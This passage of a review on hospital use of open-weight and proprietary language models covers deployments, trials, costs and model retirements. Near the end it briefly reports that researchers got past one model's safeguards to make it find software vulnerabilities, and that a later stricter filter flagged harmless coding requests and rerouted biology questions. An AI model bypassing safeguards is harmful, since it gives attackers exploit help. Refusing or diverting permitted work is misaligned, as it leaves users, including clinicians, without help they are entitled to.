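The assistant that Griot and colleagues built at Saint-Luc opens as a chat window inside Epic, the hospital's record system. When a physician starts it, Epic issues an access token for that physician and that patient, so the assistant can read only what the physician could already open. Besides the hospital's own documents, it can fetch up to ten recent letters and scan reports that other Brussels care providers have shared through a regional network. Each answer links to its sources.

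The hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency of the assistant as an in-house device under Article 5(5) and classifies it as class IIa. Before switching models, the team tests the new one on MedQA and its own tasks, and then a group of physicians tries it in practice.

In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen of them (64%) used it daily, and five stopped using it after first trying it. The hospital then opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations.

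| Purpose of the conversation | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarising | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Drafting notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Diagnosis or other decision support | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Other | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Qwen3 itself sorted each conversation by the user's first message, so a chat that began with a request for a summary and ended in a diagnosis counts as a summary. The true share of decision support is therefore probably somewhat higher than 11%.

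Many people used the assistant, but most used it lightly. The routine figures work out to an average of 14.5 conversations per person over 159 days, or one every 11 days, so the published median of one conversation per user per day must exclude days when a person did not open the assistant. After their first conversation, 54.6% of users came back at least once a week, although someone who started in October could qualify with one or two sessions.

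There is little data on errors. During the pilot, physicians rated only 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. Their reasons for the negative ratings included six omissions, three misunderstandings, two factual errors and one hallucination. In the hallucination, the model wrote that the team was considering palliative care, which the physician said was true but which appeared nowhere in the notes.

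Some of the faults originated outside the model. At least one omission occurred because the hospital's software had not indexed pathology results correctly, and GPT or Claude would have made the same omission. The model itself caused others, such as confusing preventive with therapeutic doses of anticoagulants, or misreading parts of a bleeding-risk score.

Physicians sometimes gave positive ratings to answers with mistakes. One approved an answer that had missed the details of an eye operation described in a letter. Another approved an answer that recommended bone-density checks because of hormone therapy, while noting that the patient's drug, tamoxifen, strengthens bone.

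In routine use, staff rated fewer than 1% of the assistant's answers, 90 positively and 100 negatively. Nobody systematically checked the rest, so its error rate is unknown. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals cannot rely on voluntary ratings to monitor safety, and suggest regularly checking samples of conversations or having a second model look for unsafe answers. They chose not to measure patient outcomes or time saved, because that would have required a controlled study.

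### A general chatbot in Magdeburg

*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* describes a chatbot at the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany. From March 2025, staff could use it to chat with Llama 3.2-Vision 90B, which ran on a server with one 80 GB graphics card. The chatbot was not connected to the hospital's record system. The model would take about 180 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so the hospital presumably ran a compressed copy. Meta's licence restricts the use of this image-reading model in the EU, so other European hospitals should check the terms before copying the arrangement.

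The hospital intended the chatbot for 1,484 employees. Of these, 322 registered, and 91 of those completed a survey two months after the launch. Only 27 of the 91 worked in health care. About 60% of all respondents were satisfied with the quality of the answers, and 44% said the chatbot saved them at least half an hour a week. Twelve complained of false answers, such as invented references.

These figures probably overstate the chatbot's benefits, because people who found it useless had less reason to register or to fill in a survey about it. Users also estimated the time savings themselves. Health care staff were the group most likely to use it for high-stakes work, including decision support. The model is poorly suited to that work because it sometimes produces references that don't exist and has no access to the patient's chart.

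Where researchers have measured workload, the savings have been small. Griot and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages that found no measurable reduction in workload. They also cite Kaiser Permanente, where software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes saved an estimated 15,700 hours across more than 7,000 physicians, or a little over two hours each.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

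China has the largest known use of open-weight models in hospitals, but the least information about how well they work. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and official WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. On 10 February, the first hospital announced that it was using DeepSeek. A month later 33 had done so, and by late June 48 had.

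National counts are rougher. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) counted nearly 90 large referral hospitals using it, while Shen, in *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’*, reported at least 300 hospitals of all kinds by early March 2025. None of these counts measures how many physicians use the model, and Jiang and colleagues point out that a hospital can announce a system without putting it into full use.

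The 48 hospitals announced 58 systems. They intended 35 of these to help with diagnosis, 29 with clinical notes, 28 with appointments and 23 with treatment recommendations. These plans are more ambitious than most of what staff in Brussels did with their assistant, but Chinese physicians may not use the systems as planned.

At least 37 of the 58 systems ran privately, and the announcements of the others did not specify how they were hosted. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found local hosting at every hospital that disclosed its arrangement. One of the study's authors works for a company that has developed a DeepSeek-based medical model with a hospital, but the hospitals' own posts support this finding.

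The name "DeepSeek" covers very different models. Among the 20 top-ranked hospitals that Lv and colleagues examined, six stated a model size, and five of those ran the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Of ten other early adopters, ranging from large city hospitals to smaller local ones, two ran the full model and eight used versions with 32 or 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these "distilled" versions by training other companies' models, Qwen and Llama, on R1's answers. Because they are different models, R1's high scores on published cases and examinations do not apply to them.

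Hospitals reported testing 21 of the 58 systems before use and gave results for 13. No hospital described its test cases or scoring. The diagnostic accuracy they announced ranged from 90% to 100%, whereas published studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with a known answer found 62% to 89%. The hospitals may have tested easier cases or narrower tasks, but readers can't check this without the methods. The published studies are not strong evidence either, because half of them used 21 cases or fewer and none tested a system that a hospital had installed.

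Chinese researchers raised objections early. Zeng and colleagues asked in JAMA in 2025 whether hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". According to Shen, they warned of risks to safety and privacy, of clinicians relying too much on answers that are plausible but wrong, and of the extra work of checking answers when time is short. Jiang and colleagues add that hospitals feel pressure not to appear outdated, and that China's rules for generative AI mainly bind the companies that supply it and place few duties on the hospitals that use it. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* discusses liability when a patient is harmed.

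Other physicians welcomed the change. In *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*, Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), three neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, argued that DeepSeek removes several obstacles to using language models in hospitals, chiefly privacy and cost. They may well be right, but the objectors worry mainly about whether DeepSeek's advice is sound. A review by Zhang and others (2026) found that the evidence on DeepSeek in health care was still mostly low-quality and based on simulations.

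### GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from real care concerns a proprietary model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda Health uses it in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, works inside the clinics' record system and leaves every decision to the clinician. Each time a clinician finishes a field such as the history or the diagnosis, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a colour and a short explanation. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the clinician can choose to open, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

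Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said that only about half of the tool's suggestions were helpful, though they were seldom wrong.

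*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared just under 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main study period, from March to mid-April 2025. Its error rates are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and numbers needed to treat.

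| Type of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool reduced every type of error, but the physicians reviewing the visits still found a treatment error in about half of those where clinicians had the tool. The reviewers may have been strict, and when two of them rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict.

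A more serious problem is that the raters judged the care from the notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the ratings without improving the care. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

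The way Penda introduced the tool seems to have greatly affected its results. In the first month, diagnostic errors fell by only 6% and treatment errors by 4%, and neither change was statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see them. The software had also slowed down as more clinicians used it at once. Penda's engineers brought the average response time under three seconds, and its managers coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20%, against 40% in the group without the tool.

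Penda trains its clinicians not to write names or numbers in their notes. When its data team checked the notes for the study, it found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 notes, far fewer than the models left in the long cancer notes from Houston. A clinic with short, standard notes can therefore send text to an outside model with much less risk of revealing patients' identities than a cancer ward can.

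### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) describes a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, with patients' outcomes as the main measure. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which removed personal identifiers before GPT-4o processed the notes. The new team included three of the earlier study's Penda Health authors but nobody from OpenAI, and the Gates Foundation paid for the trial.

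Researchers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know the patient's group reviewed each reported event.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
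| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw count of treatment failures was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the clinics contributed very unequally to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it. Michigan Public reported the adjusted figure as a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, which readers could easily mistake for a fall in the actual number.

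The trial by Agweyu and colleagues did not show that the tool helped patients, but it did not rule out a modest benefit. They had designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because few patients in primary care come to harm.

The notes did improve, as in the earlier study. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. More specific measures mostly did not change. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often as those without it, and were no more likely to detect high blood pressure or malnutrition.

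The same panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought most of the clinicians' decisions about how far to follow it were unjustified. Clinicians often followed good advice only partly, which may be one reason the tool did not clearly improve outcomes.

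No serious adverse event was traced to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. It also covered only one private urban network, which already audited its clinicians' work. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that the findings need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

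Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a design that depends less on the quality of the notes. Health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics then assessed the plans without knowing which had received feedback, and laboratory tests provided a further check. A hospital could copy this design for its own evaluation, because it produces a plan from before the feedback and one from after it for each patient.

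### Hospital agreements with OpenAI and OpenEvidence

Large hospitals have signed agreements for proprietary tools without waiting for evidence on outcomes. On 28 July 2026, Sheba Medical Center in Israel announced that it would be OpenAI's first hospital partner outside the United States. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026) reports that Sheba's staff will get a tool that answers clinical questions with citations, and that the hospital will add its own protocols so the answers reflect local practice. OpenAI will not train its models on Sheba's data, and clinicians remain responsible for all decisions.

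Mount Sinai has made an arrangement with OpenEvidence similar to those at Cedars-Sinai and UTMB. UTMB reports growing use, which shows that clinicians like having the tool within reach. It doesn't show how accurate the tool is, because clinicians would also return to one that was fast, convenient and occasionally wrong.

### Why deployments do not show which kind of model is safer

The Brussels deployment is a single example, but it is enough to show that a hospital can run a large open-weight model for a thousand users. Logs are enough to measure uptake, but measuring the effect on workload requires timed work and a comparison group, which neither Brussels nor Magdeburg had. Showing that one kind of model is safer requires testing both kinds on the same job for similar patients, and none of these hospitals has published such a comparison.

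Comparing results from Brussels and Penda cannot show which model works better. Brussels used Qwen3 mainly to search and summarise a university hospital's records, while Penda used GPT-4o to check the decisions of clinical officers in busy clinics. Penda looked for errors systematically and found many, whereas Brussels relied on volunteers and recorded few. The difference in reported errors mainly reflects how thoroughly each site looked, so it is not evidence that Qwen3, the local model, was safer. At Penda, the apparent benefit grew from the first month to the next although the model stayed the same, so a difference between two hospitals could easily come from staff training or software speed.

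Two hospitals come close to having both open-weight and proprietary models. Peking University First Hospital lists a local DeepSeek-R1 alongside Qwen-Plus, which is probably proprietary, but Lv and colleagues don't compare the two. At Sheba, *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models* compared six GPT and Gemini models on real notes, in what are described as "offline deployments" within the hospital's infrastructure. All six are proprietary, so the study provides no evidence about open-weight models. For the GPT models, "offline" probably means a closed cloud account.

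A trial comparing the two kinds of model on patient outcomes would have to be very large. If switching from one good model to another had half the effect in Mateen's estimate, the trial would need four times as many patients, or more than half a million.

Penda used a method that could let hospitals compare two models more cheaply. For clinicians without the tool, it ran AI Consult in "shadow mode", in which the model read the notes and the software stored its answers without showing them to anyone. A hospital could run a local model this way behind the proprietary one it already uses, or the reverse, and have physicians review the cases where the two disagree, without knowing which model gave which answer. They would also need to check a sample of cases where the models agree, since both may be wrong. This would compare the two models' advice on the same patients at the point when a clinician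 could have used it, though it would not show whether patients recover sooner.

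## What each arrangement costs to buy, run and keep available

A hospital that ran a second model in shadow mode would pay for both. A vendor charges for all the text its model processes, while a local machine costs nearly the same whether it answers ten questions a day or a thousand. People who favour local models often cite their low cost, as the Peking neurosurgeons did for DeepSeek. Whether a local model costs less depends mostly on how many questions the hospital asks and whether it counts the salaries of the people who run the machine.

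### Two formulas and a break-even point

Vendors charge one price for input tokens (the text sent to the model) and a higher one for output tokens (the text it writes). The yearly cost of an API is:

API cost = cases × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and vendors bill that reasoning as output even when the user never sees it. The yearly cost of a local machine is:

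local cost = hardware price ÷ working life in years + power + maintenance + staff

The staff term should cover only the work that local hosting adds. A hospital needs people to connect either kind of model to its records and to check the answers. The two costs are equal at this number of cases:

break-even cases per year = local cost ÷ API cost of one case

This treats power as a fixed cost, which is close enough because electricity is a small part of the total.

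### A small machine and a large server

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices as Astra's for Anthropic's top model. A case with 12,500 input tokens (roughly the 50,000 characters that the Brussels assistant collects) and 2,000 output tokens, including reasoning, would cost 18 cents with Astra or Fable (10 cents for input and 8 for output) and 4.5 cents with Sol.

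The single-GPU example is Nvidia's DGX Spark, the small machine on which Qiu and colleagues ran their 4B model. It has enough memory for a compressed model of about 30 billion parameters. Its price rose from $3,999 to $4,699 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*. The example for a model above 200 billion parameters is a server with eight H200 cards, like the one in Brussels, at an assumed price of $350,000.

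The other figures are also assumptions, which a hospital should replace with its own. Both machines last four years, electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and annual maintenance costs a tenth of the purchase price. An engineer who costs $150,000 a year spends a tenth of their time on the small machine or all of it on the server.

| Yearly cost | Single-GPU machine | Eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|
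| Hardware | $1,175 | $87,500 |
| Power | $260 | $7,900 |
| Maintenance | $470 | $35,000 |
| Extra staff | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | About $16,900 | About $280,400 |
| Break-even against Astra or Fable | 94,000 cases | 1.6 million cases |
| Break-even against Sol | 376,000 cases | 6.2 million cases |

A realistic figure for low use of the server is about 58,000 answers a year, based on the Brussels assistant's 14,910 conversations in 159 days and the pilot's average of 1.7 answers per conversation. For the small machine, low use is 5,000 cases a year, or 20 per working day.

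| Machine and use | Local cost | Sol | Astra or Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, 5,000 cases | $16,900 ($3.38 each) | $225 | $900 |
| Single GPU, 200,000 cases | $16,900 (8.5 cents each) | $9,000 | $36,000 |
| Server, 58,000 cases | $280,400 ($4.83 each) | $2,600 | $10,400 |
| Server, 3 million cases | $280,400 (9.3 cents each) | $135,000 | $540,000 |

At the Brussels volume, the server costs about 27 times as much as the most expensive API in the table. This comparison does not use Saint-Luc's actual spending, and the hospital's server may also do other work. Even if each answer occupied the whole server for half a minute, 58,000 answers would take under 500 hours a year, and the hospital would still pay for the other 8,000 hours. A hospital that already owns such a server would therefore benefit from finding bulk work to run overnight, because the extra cases cost almost nothing.

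At high use, both machines are cheaper than Astra or Fable, but not Sol. If the small machine takes about a minute per case, it would have to run 17 hours a day to break even with Sol. Comparing costs with Astra also overstates the small machine's value, because no 30B model is as capable as Astra.

Staff make up nearly nine-tenths of the small machine's cost. Without staff costs, it breaks even against Astra at about 10,600 cases and against Sol at about 42,000. A hospital whose engineers already run similar machines might reasonably leave out staff costs, and so might the Mainz researchers, whose models ran on an ordinary notebook.

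Open-weight models can be cheap to use without local hardware if an outside host runs them. In the spring, Zhang and colleagues recorded prices for GLM-5.1 of $0.95 per million input tokens and $3.15 per million output tokens. The same case costs 1.8 cents at those prices, though a host that signs a hospital's privacy agreement may charge more. Renting a whole machine by the hour also avoids the purchase price, but the hospital still pays for idle hours.

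OpenAI charges about 10% more to process API data within one region, and Anthropic charges about 10% more to process it only in the United States. A hospital that buys through its own cloud account faces a similar surcharge. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that older model at $11 and $55 per million tokens within a region, against $10 and $50 globally. Follow-up questions cost less if Astra has stored the patient's record from an earlier question, because rereading it costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8. The first request costs somewhat more, and the hospital should check that its retention terms allow the storage.

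### What published estimates leave out

Some published estimates favour local models much more strongly. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Qwen3-235B on four A100 cards would pay for itself in 4 to 34 months, depending on the API it replaced. Models of about 30 billion parameters on a $2,000 card would do so in 0.3 to 3 months.

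Their hardware figure covers only the graphics cards, not the rest of the server, and they left staffing and maintenance to future work. They also assumed the machine runs at full capacity throughout office hours. This makes their advice misleading for small businesses, which they describe as using under 10 million tokens a month. They estimate that the card for one 32B model would pay for itself in 2.3 months compared with using GPT-5, but this assumes almost 127 million tokens a month. At 10 million, it would take at least 28 months.

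Pan and colleagues also assumed two output tokens for every input token. Hospital work usually involves more input than output, because a model reads a long record and writes a short answer. Reversing the ratio while keeping the total number of tokens the same lengthens Qwen3-235B's break-even period against GPT-5 from 34 months to about 59. But a server reads text faster than it writes it, so a hospital with enough work could process more tokens and shorten that period.

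Mansuri and colleagues put the cost per head-CT report at $0.0024 for GPT-4o and $0.00016 for their own fine-tuned model, about a fifteenth as much. They estimated that running a model locally would pay off at roughly 900 reports a year.

That break-even counts only $6 in set-up costs, for labelling the training reports and fine-tuning the model once. The price of the $8,000 card is included in the cost per report, assuming the card processes 4,500 reports an hour for 4,000 hours a year, or 18 million reports a year. A hospital that has to buy the card for this task would need about 1.1 million reports a year to recover its price over three years, even if power and staff cost nothing. With 20,000 reports a year, the hospital would pay $48 a year for GPT-4o, compared with about $2,700 a year for the card.

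API prices have also fallen since. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and sells it at $0.05 and $0.25 per million tokens in a half-price tier. At full price, which would be twice that, one report would cost about $0.0001, less than with the local model at full load. This estimate holds only if Luna answers without lengthy reasoning, and the hospital would first have to test Luna's accuracy on these reports.

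### Cost per decision

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because models use very different numbers of tokens. In the oncology study, all 2,005 decisions cost $3.73 with GLM-5.1, $20.68 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $38.60 with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a lower price per token than GLM-5.1 but cost $10.29, nearly three times as much, so it must have used far more tokens.

Claude scored higher than GLM-5.1 on the guideline decisions, at an extra cost of about $3.60 for each 0.01 of score. Zhang and colleagues treat GLM-5.1 as the better value at its level of accuracy, and by API fees it is. But for a thousand decisions, a hospital would pay only about $8.50 more for Claude and get roughly 47 more right answers, or 18 cents per extra right answer. The team used every model through the same commercial API, so these figures don't include the cost of running GLM-5.1 on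 a hospital's own server.

Running a case several times to check whether the answers agree multiplies the cost. Qiu and colleagues counted the runs a system needs for each correct diagnosis it accepts. With a target of 95% accuracy among accepted cases, a system using their single-run score needed 1.34 runs, while one checking agreement between five runs needed 6.84. With a 98% target, the figures were 1.71 and 8.30. The five-run figures exceed five because the system also uses five runs on each case it refers to a clinician.

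If a consultation cost 18 cents, the five-run method would add about a dollar to the cost of each correct diagnosis. Simulated consultations have many turns, so the real figure could be higher. On a hospital's own machine, the four extra runs mainly add waiting time, because they delay every other patient in the queue. Qiu and colleagues accept the delay for background work, but in live outpatient care they would send the case straight to a clinician if the single-run score is not reliable enough.

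### A clinician's minute and a wrong diagnosis

If a physician's time costs the hospital $3 a minute, the 18-cent API fee equals less than four seconds of it. The oncologists who checked answers for Zhang and colleagues needed about two minutes for each, which would cost $6 at this rate, compared with at most 2 cents for the model to generate the answer.

Small differences in speed or accuracy can therefore outweigh the savings from local hosting. In the example of 200,000 cases a year, the small machine saves about $19,000 compared with Astra. If it kept physicians waiting ten seconds longer per case, the extra time would cost $100,000. If its weaker advice led to two more serious errors a year, each costing $10,000 in extra treatment, that would cancel the saving, even without counting the harm to the patients. None of the published comparisons could detect a difference of two errors in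 200,000 cases.

The same reasoning can favour the local model. If it is just as accurate and fast, no such cost offsets the saving. In bulk extraction, no physician has to wait for each answer, so fees and hardware matter more. A hospital that needs an answer from each of several million old notes has the best financial case for its own server, particularly if it would otherwise use a top-priced model.

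### Prices that move after the purchase

Buying hardware locks in much of a hospital's cost for years, while API prices keep changing. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July 2026. After a cut of that size, a hospital has to run five times as many cases before its own hardware costs less than the API. Anthropic and OpenAI both priced their newest top models 20% below the ones they replaced.

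Nvidia has told its largest customers that servers with its newer chips will in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of memory prices, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026). A 15% increase would add $52,500 to the price of a $350,000 server. A hospital that buys before the increase will pay less than one that waits, but the increase doesn't make owning a server any cheaper relative to using the API.

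API prices can rise too. OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra will go from three times the standard rate to six times on 1 March 2027. A hospital with its own machine avoids such increases, and some finance departments may prefer a predictable bill to a lower one.

### Retired models

Vendors regularly switch off older models, which forces hospitals using them to test replacements. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal reasons require faster action. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*.

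Much of the published evidence on proprietary models concerns versions that hospitals can no longer buy or soon won't be able to.

| Model | Notice | Retirement | Medical use or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Finding conditions in American notes |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Radiology cases |
| GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | Penda's clinics in Kenya |
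| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | Finding errors in radiology reports |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | Radiology cases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None yet | Not before 17 February 2027 | Cancer decisions |

GPT-4o is the most serious loss, because Penda's randomised trial used it. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but a clinic network in Nairobi may not be able to afford that. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, and it may well be better, but the trial did not test it.

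Retesting would take about 870 shared cases, based on the earlier calculation for a 3-point margin. If clinicians spent two minutes marking each of the new model's answers, they would need 29 hours, which would cost about $5,200 at $3 a minute. Two minutes is optimistic for a diagnosis from a full record. At ten minutes, marking would cost about $26,000, far more than the API fees of a hospital with the Brussels volume.

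Fine-tuned models are even less certain to stay available, because OpenAI retires them along with the model they were built on. It has also closed fine-tuning to new customers, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model and keep using it for years has good reason to choose one with open weights.

Models bought through a cloud company can also be retired. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own retirement dates for Claude models, and Anthropic advises cloud customers to look up the dates instead of waiting for an email. Settings can also be withdrawn. In October 2026 a new version of Anthropic's API dropped the temperature setting, which controls how much a model varies its wording. Zhang and colleagues had set it to zero for every model in the oncology test. A hospital that validated a model with that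 setting would have to stay on an older version of the API or test the model again.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

A government order can also make a model unavailable without notice. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control order barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. It announced the same day that it was disabling both for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government had acted on a report that researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities.

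Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, but at first only on Anthropic's own services. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for those companies to restore it, so a hospital using its own cloud account could have been without it for longer. Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of organisations. The US government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

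The order probably did little direct harm to hospitals, because Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier and its older ones stayed available. A hospital that had already tested Claude Opus 4.8 could have switched to it the same evening. But the order was aimed at foreign nationals, who make up nearly all the staff of a hospital in Brussels or Nairobi. A similar order covering older models would leave those staff without any Anthropic model. The US government has no comparable way to disable a model that a hospital has already downloaded.

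When Fable 5 came back, it also had a stricter safety filter, trained by Anthropic, that flagged more harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. The current Fable 5.2 also has a biology filter, which sends many biology questions to a weaker model. A clinician who asks about a dangerous infection could therefore get an answer from a model the hospital never tested. The hospital should test the substitute model too and record which model produced each answer.

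### Keeping a local model fixed

A hospital with open weights can keep the same model for as long as its hardware lasts. Mansuri and colleagues count this among the main advantages of local models, because hospitals have to repeat validation when vendors change theirs. The answers depend not only on the weights but also on the compression, the program that runs the model, the instructions and the retrieval software, so the hospital should store the exact version of each with its test results. The Finnish models that failed at 8 bits but worked at 4 show how much compression can matter.

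A frozen model also becomes outdated, because its training data don't cover drugs approved later. Retrieval can supply a new guideline but cannot improve the model's reasoning. The hospital still has to install security patches on the server, and should repeat at least a short test after each one. To switch to a much better model, staff have to download it, check the licence, compare it with the old one and retrain users. The hospital can choose when to switch, but paying clinicians to mark the model's answers costs the same as when a vendor retires a model.

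A hospital's hardware may be too small for the next model, just as the Brussels server is too small for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Small models have improved quickly, so a hospital with one card may get a better model and pay only for testing it. A hospital that wants to keep running models close to the best available may have to buy a new server before the old one wears out.

Keeping the model available costs extra too. A single server has no backup, and a second one would add about $130,000 a year in the example above. One engineer cannot cover nights, holidays and illness, and if that person resigns, the hospital may have nobody who can repair the system or test a replacement. A second engineer would add another $150,000. A hospital that uses the model only to draft letters can probably tolerate a weekend without it and avoid these extra costs, but an emergency department that has built its work around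 the model cannot.

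## Choosing a model for a particular setting

An emergency department and an office that drafts letters may need different models, even in the same hospital, because they differ in how serious a wrong answer would be, how sensitive their text is and how long they can wait for a repair. People who advise hospitals take three positions on which of these should take priority.

### Three positions

Nahm and colleagues argue for using local models by default in dermatology, where a record often includes photographs of the patient. A leaked photograph cannot be made private again, even if a contract makes the vendor liable for misusing the record. A hospital that uses a cloud model also depends on data policies and prices that the vendor can change. Nahm and colleagues mention a British teledermatology platform that disclosed patients' photographs without proper authorisation in 2021. They advise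 against cloud models for stigmatised conditions, such as sexually transmitted infections, unless there is a clear justification.

They also concede that a local model is only as private as the hospital's own security, and *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) gives a similar warning. According to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026), ordinary large-scale breaches are often a simpler way to get patient data than attacks on a model.

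The second position is that a hospital should use the most accurate model the law allows, because a missed diagnosis also harms patients, often irreversibly. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States, though a better model could prevent only some of that harm. Sheba and Penda Health have both chosen OpenAI's models, which is consistent with this position, whatever their reasons were. Even Nahm and colleagues accept its main premise, that proprietary models still lead on the hardest diagnostic reasoning. The argument is weaker where the lead is small, or where clinicians don't act on the model's advice, as often happened at Penda.

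The third position is to use a local model for most cases and pass the hard ones to a stronger model. Nahm and colleagues accept this for difficult diagnoses, provided there is a contract and the patient explicitly consents. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend, based on their cancer test, using the model that handles each decision best. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes starting with cheap models, then escalating to mid-range models, top models and finally human reviewers. All of these approaches depend on software that can identify the hard cases.

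### Tests of routing between models

Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, simulated routing questions between a local model and a stronger cloud model, using 1,113 de-identified reports on mouth cancer from a hospital in Kolkata. The local model, which had 4 billion parameters, answered 25 questions about each report by choosing from fixed lists, and gave a probability for each choice. Alone, it got 91.7% of the answers right. When the cloud model took over every question where that probability was below 0.94, accuracy rose to 98.2%, close to the 98.6% the cloud model got alone. The local model still answered 62% of the questions.

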